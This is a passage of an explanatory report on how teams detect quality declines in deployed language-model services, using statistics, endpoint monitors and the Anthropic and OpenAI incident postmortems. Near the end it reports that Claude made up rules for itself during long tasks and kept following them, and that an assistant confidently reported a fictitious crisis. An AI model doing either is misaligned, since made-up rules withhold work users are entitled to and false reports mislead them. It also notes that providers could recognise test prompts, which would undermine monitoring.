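Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on the programming test HumanEval. Across pairs of endpoints and model versions, the distance explained about 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy gap, but it did not show which of the two was better.

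Many individual results can change while the average stays the same, as in the compressed models described earlier. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, stored the weights of a model judge, Qwen2.5-7B, as 4-bit numbers and had it repeat 2,985 comparisons between answers. It reversed 190 decisions, 94 from right to wrong and 96 from wrong to right. A sensitive test should detect this change, even though accuracy rose by only 0.07 percentage points. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) warns that users may still notice very different answers when changes like these cancel out in the average.

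Changes in hardware can also trigger an alarm. Stability Monitor, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and adds up the evidence of a change over time. In December 2025 it flagged a model served by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. There is no evidence that the answers got worse. A month earlier, the monitor had flagged another provider, DeepInfra, at almost every check, so users could not tell from the alarms when an important change took place.

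Added instructions can also make a test report a difference when the model is the same. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether resellers provide the model they advertise. The researchers send five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each, which cost $0.003 to $0.048 for the four models they priced. For those four models, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct. But only one in 16 comparisons involved an unchanged model, so the test could have wrongly reported a difference in up to 8% of those cases. When the researchers kept DeepSeek's Flash model but added an instruction, such as one to answer in lowercase, the test reported a difference at least 99% of the time.

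Flagging a new system prompt is correct if the question is whether the deployed system has changed, but it is a false alarm if the question is whether a reseller has substituted a cheaper model. To detect substitution, *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, such as Gmail or Outlook for sending an email. When system prompts were added to unchanged models, model equality testing wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time, compared with 7% for the test of tool choices. The tool-choice test also distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, but these differences were much larger than those a small update would cause.

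### What a silent alarm leaves out

If a test finds no change, the result applies only to the endpoint and prompts the tester used. One-token requests to an API bypass the harness, so they could not have revealed the faults in Claude Code that left Anthropic's API unaffected. They would also miss a fault in image processing, and probably a setting that only shortens long answers.

Faults that affect few requests are also hard to catch. If a fault affects 1% of requests at random, a 15-request check has only a 14% chance of including at least one affected request, and one odd answer would rarely trigger an alarm. Larger samples help. In simulations where a reseller sent a fixed share of requests to another model, Miao and colleagues estimated that share with a typical error below two percentage points, but this took 2,500 requests. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and treat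 them differently from ordinary traffic.

### A sensitive alarm first, a paired comparison second

Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking as a cheap first alarm that prompts a closer investigation, which should be a paired comparison of quality. The old version may be gone by then, so the team should save its answers to a fixed set of tasks while the system is stable. If an alarm persists for several checks, the team runs the same tasks again and compares the old and new answers as described earlier. If 10% of the tasks flip between right and wrong, about 310 tasks are enough to detect a five-point change with 80% power.

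The alarm also gives the team a date. Someone who searches months of noisy scores for the moment when quality fell will usually find a bad week by chance. The alarm doesn't use the scores, so comparing scores before and after its date avoids this selection. The comparison can still be affected by other events from the same days, such as a new harness version.

If the paired comparison finds no significant difference after a clear alarm, the team still needs an equivalence test before it calls the change harmless for its own tasks. Scores can also fall without an alarm. The team can then run the saved tasks through both the API and the product its users see. If only the product's answers have got worse, the likely causes are its harness, system prompt or settings.

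## Why did evaluations miss real declines that users had noticed?

Users can notice a real decline that the provider's own tests miss. Anthropic confirmed two such cases, in September 2025 and April 2026. In both cases, the company at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and the faults were outside the model's weights.

### September 2025: three faults in the servers

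Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September.

| Fault | What went wrong | Models | Dates (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix deployed September 4 |
| Corrupted output | Misconfigured servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | August 25–28; August 25 – September 2 |
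| Token selection | The software sometimes dropped the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From August 25 or 26; reversed September 4 (Haiku) and September 12 (Opus) |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. On September 9, Anthropic described the affected share as "a small percentage" in its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025). That was a fair description of the first weeks, but it understated the share in the worst hour.

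Routing was also "sticky", which means that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests would probably go there too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 20 requests, and 0.8% of all requests go wrong. If each request is routed independently, about 150 people get at least one bad answer, and nearly all of them get only one. If routing is perfectly sticky, eight people get 20 bad answers each and the other 992 get none. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but with sticky routing, users can reasonably disagree about whether the model has collapsed.

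Over several weeks, a fault that affects a small share of requests can reach many people. If 0.8% of requests get a bad answer, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of getting at least one. About 30% of the Claude Code users who were active during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

The second fault produced some obvious symptoms, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question. Anthropic had already announced a 56.5-hour decline in Opus 4.1 at the end of August, according to Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. The dates match the second fault, which continued to affect Sonnet 4 for another five days.

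The third fault looked much more like chance, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Some parts of the software handled probabilities as 16-bit numbers and others as 32-bit numbers, so their calculations could differ on which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed another error, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

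Anthropic admitted that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations", and gave other reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could still pass a task after a bad step. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change, because such changes were routine.

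### How a partial fault disappears in an average

If a fault lowers the pass rate by d on a share f of requests and leaves the rest alone, the overall pass rate falls by:

fall in the average = f × d

The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the fall in the overall pass rate, so a fault that affects a tenth as many requests takes about a hundred times as many items to detect. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, so the table assumes their pass rate dropped 30 percentage points from the usual 60%. It uses the earlier sample-size formula for independent samples, with 80% power.

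| Share of requests affected | Fall in the average (points) | Items needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (the peak on Amazon's Bedrock service) | 0.054 | about 13 million |
| 0.8% (Anthropic's own service at first) | 0.24 | about 650,000 |
| 16% (the worst hour) | 4.8 | about 1,600 |
| 100% | 30 | about 40 |

Testing both versions on the same items helps, but not enough. If 10% of the items flip between right and wrong from one run to the other, a paired test still needs about 136,000 items to detect a fall of 0.24 percentage points. Kübler and colleagues found suggestive evidence of a similarly small fall with far fewer items, but their flip rate was less than half as high.

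So no ordinary benchmark could have detected the routing fault in its first three weeks by its effect on the average. By August 31, a test of ordinary size could have done so, if it had run during the worst hours and sent its requests through the same router as customers' requests. A test sent straight to a correctly configured server would not encounter the fault, however many items it included. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one.

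### April 2026: the same weights in a worse product

In spring 2026, Anthropic traced a second wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. The API was unaffected, so a developer who sent the same prompts straight to the API would have found no decline, even though Claude Code users were getting worse results from the same weights.

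**Lower default effort (March 4 to April 7).** Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its evaluations had detected slightly worse results at medium effort, with much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the decline acceptable. It later called this the wrong tradeoff. Users could choose high effort, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent.

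**Discarded reasoning (March 26 to April 10).** Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. To make old sessions faster to resume, Anthropic meant to clear this reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. The bug also made the servers reprocess text they would otherwise have kept in a cache, which probably used up customers' allowances faster.

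From April 16 to April 20, a new line in the system prompt told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had tested the change internally for several weeks and seen no decline. During the investigation, it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reversed the change.

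If the 3% drop means three percentage points, a test with independent samples and a pass rate near 60% needs about 4,200 items per version to detect it. A paired test in which 10% of items flip between pass and fail needs about 870. Anthropic did not publish the size or number of its evaluations, so the drop could be due to chance, although a similar drop in two models makes that less plausible. Removing one line of a prompt takes little effort, so Anthropic did not need conclusive evidence to do it. Anthropic had also introduced the limit on the day it released Opus 4.7, so users who switched that day could not tell whether the new model or the new instruction had made their results worse.

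The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and a typical benchmark starts each task in a new session. Two unrelated changes also hid it. One was an experiment run only inside the company, and the other, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

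Some customers mostly used the kind of session that the bug affected. Willison had 11 open sessions that he had left idle for an hour or longer, and he estimated that he wrote more prompts in such sessions than in new ones. A user who started a new session for every task would not have encountered the bug.

### Testing by route, platform and session type

Testers can avoid dilution by measuring each part of the traffic separately. About 40 items sent to the wrong servers before the fault and 40 after it would be enough to detect the assumed drop from 60% to 30%. If a provider tests ten combinations of route and hardware and applies the Bonferroni correction, it needs about 67 items for each combination per period. The total of 670 per period is about a thousandth of the number needed to detect the drop in the overall average.

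A provider that records which server handled each request can also sort its results by server afterwards. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a random sample of 5,000 would contain about 40 of them, enough to show a gap of 30 points from the rest. When routing is sticky, the sample should contain only one request from each session, because several bad answers from one session are not independent evidence.

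Companies that test new features on websites have the same problem when a feature reaches only some visitors. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes the usual solution, called triggered analysis, which includes only the users the change affected. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) notes that finding every case in which the old and new versions produce different outputs takes a lot of work, and analyses what happens when a company checks only a sample.

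For a model, the useful groups follow from the ways in which the system can treat requests differently:

- The platform matters because one can have a fault that another lacks. The corrupted output of August 2025 did not affect Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud services, so a customer could have run the same items there as a concurrent control.
- Server type and route matter most to the provider, since customers usually can't see them.
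- Session type includes new, long and resumed sessions. A test for the March bug would have had to pause a task for more than an hour and then continue it.
- The user's own set-up includes the operating system, the version of the harness and the tools connected to it.

OpenAI tried this approach in October 2025, after complaints about Codex, its coding agent. Its usual product metrics showed no problem. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large cause. The team ran evaluations on each type of hardware and trained statistical models to find which features of a request predicted whether users kept using the product. Both pointed to slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI then removed. The team also found that results got worse each time Codex summarised a long conversation to make room for more text, and that more and more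 sessions were using this feature. A separate bug sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

OpenAI's investigation also missed a fault that was active at the time. From October 1, Codex removed certain settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries, according to *Ghost in the Codex Machine* by johnzfitch, the developer who traced the fault in January 2026. Most users noticed nothing, but some scientific programs fell back on much slower methods. One matrix calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. The investigation had compared every version of Codex since 0.40, including versions from before and after the fault first appeared in 0.43. The fault most likely went unnoticed because the test machines did not depend on those settings. To find it, the investigation would have needed to split results by the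 user's set-up as well as by version.

### How much evidence is a surge of complaints?

Complaints also rise when nothing is wrong, so a surge should raise the estimated probability of a fault without settling the matter. Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in any given month there is a 10% chance that a system has developed a serious fault. Complaints surge in 60% of months with a new fault and in 20% of months without one, because of rumours, harder tasks or rising standards. Then:

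P(fault | surge) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06/0.24 = 25%

Out of 100 months, ten have a fault, and six of those ten have a surge. The other 90 months have 18 surges, so six of the 24 surges follow a real fault. Someone who dismisses every surge will be right three times out of four but will miss all six of those faults.

The result depends heavily on the prior, here 10%. A prior of 2% would give a probability of 6% after the surge, and a prior of 30% would give 56%. Willison wrote in August 2025 that complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded, which is a reason not to choose a high prior, but nobody has counted how many surges had a real cause. We can't estimate that share from the confirmed cases, because surges without a real cause are seldom reported publicly.

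Further evidence changes the estimate in the same way. The last three rows of the next table each start from the 25% estimate that follows the surge.

| Evidence | Probability with a fault | Probability without a fault | Updated probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge of complaints | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| A 1,000-item test finds nothing, and a fault would lower the average by 0.24 points | 94.9% | 95% | 25% |
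| A test with 80% power finds nothing | 20% | 95% | 7% |
| Several users independently report the same rare symptom | 40% | 2% | 87% |

In the second row, the clean result leaves the estimate at 25% because the test would almost certainly have missed the fault. The last row shows why specific reports are stronger evidence than general ones. Many people will call a healthy model "dumber", but very few will see one put Thai characters in an English answer. A hundred posts that repeat one viral complaint should count as roughly one report, since their writers did not notice the problem independently.

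Even a fault that affects a small share of requests can cause a surge in bad answers that users notice. If a service handles ten million requests a day, a fault in 0.8% of them produces 80,000 bad answers.

Users sometimes notice faults that automatic checks cannot detect. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes silent failures, in which a server reports success and passes every health check although the answer is wrong, so users experience a vague, intermittent loss of quality. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied 22 such incidents in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 automated tests. A person looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, after 13 hours to 60 days. In one incident, the assistant received an error page instead of data and confidently reported a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that had not happened.

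The 70% overstates how much people add to automatic checks in general, because Wu included only incidents in which the checks had shown nothing wrong at first. It also comes from a single system with one human operator. But Wu also found that 67 of the system's checks had been running empty commands for months, so they could never have failed. Other teams' checks could have the same defect. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each check raises an alarm.

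The model's own explanation is very weak evidence, because a model has no information about its provider's servers or decisions beyond what it has read. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that when an analyst asked Claude about the complaints in April 2026, it replied that Anthropic had reduced its default thinking depth but that claims of secret weakening were overstated. In November 2026, some users took Claude's apologies as confessions that it had sabotaged their work. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports an objection from Drew Breunig, who founded the company Cmpnd, that a model almost always apologises after a failed session, even when its decision was right.

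Finding a fault after a surge in complaints does not prove that the fault caused the surge, because engineers who search a large service for a week will probably find something wrong with it. OpenAI's language-switching bug was real, but it affected under 0.25% of sessions, so it can explain only a few of the complaints about Codex. The evidence is stronger when a fault's timing or symptoms match the complaints. In August 2025, complaints jumped on the day the routing fault spread, and in spring 2026 users described forgetfulness, which the reasoning bug would produce.

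### Users who felt dismissed

*Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post by a Claude Code user, said that users had not imagined the decline. Users were angrier the following spring. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, accused the Claude Code team of "gaslighting" people who raised concerns and said the experience made users doubt their own work. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed Anthropic's explanation but called the month-long wait for it "crummy". His team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code.

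Some figures in the dispute were not good evidence. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Those differences are far too small to show that Claude Code declined that spring, and they compare different models. Stella Laurenzo's logs, discussed earlier, did show large changes, but most of those changes came before the three confirmed faults.

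Anthropic denied hiding anything. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, before Anthropic published its findings, Boris Cherny said the company had lowered the default effort because users complained that Claude consumed too many tokens, and that a pop-up had told them about the change. This was true of the effort setting, but by then the reasoning bug was also affecting users, and no pop-up had mentioned it. A user who had already switched back to high effort could still have had a real problem because of the bug.

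Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but denied degrading its models to cope. Lower effort does save computing power. The reasoning bug made the servers process more text, so it doesn't fit that suspicion well, although one commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* suspected that the original plan to clear old reasoning was meant to cut costs. Performance tests can't show whether Anthropic made either change to save computing power.

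Anthropic's assurance in April that it never intentionally degrades its models became harder to accept in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on some answers about language-model research. Anthropic meant the limits to stop people from using the model to develop rival systems. It withdrew them after two days, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic ante quejas* (2026). In an apology quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that invisible safeguards could be aimed more narrowly. That narrowness also makes them hard to detect with a general benchmark, as with a routing fault.

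When users complained of sabotage again in November, Anthropic denied training Claude to do this but confirmed part of what they described. During long tasks, Claude can make up rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. Infobae reports that Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own work. The company advised users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones until a later version corrects the problem. An evaluation of short tasks would probably miss this behaviour too.

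### What Anthropic promised to change

In September 2025, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and continuous quality tests on its production systems. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening user privacy, and added a check for unexpected characters. These measures address the server faults well, but they could easily miss a fault in the harness, such as those of January and March 2026, if the tests send requests straight to the API.

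Anthropic's April 2026 promises cover more of the product. The company said more of its staff would use exactly the same build of Claude Code as customers, and it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also planned to improve its automated code review. Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug when given the faulty code and the related repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it involves only one bug, and Anthropic already knew where to look.

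Anthropic also promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make Claude less capable. A gradual release provides a concurrent control, but the provider has to compare users of the old and new versions directly. If 5% of users receive a change that lowers their pass rate by three percentage points, the average over all users falls by only 0.15 points. Both groups also need to include people who resume old sessions, or a bug like the one in March could go unnoticed.
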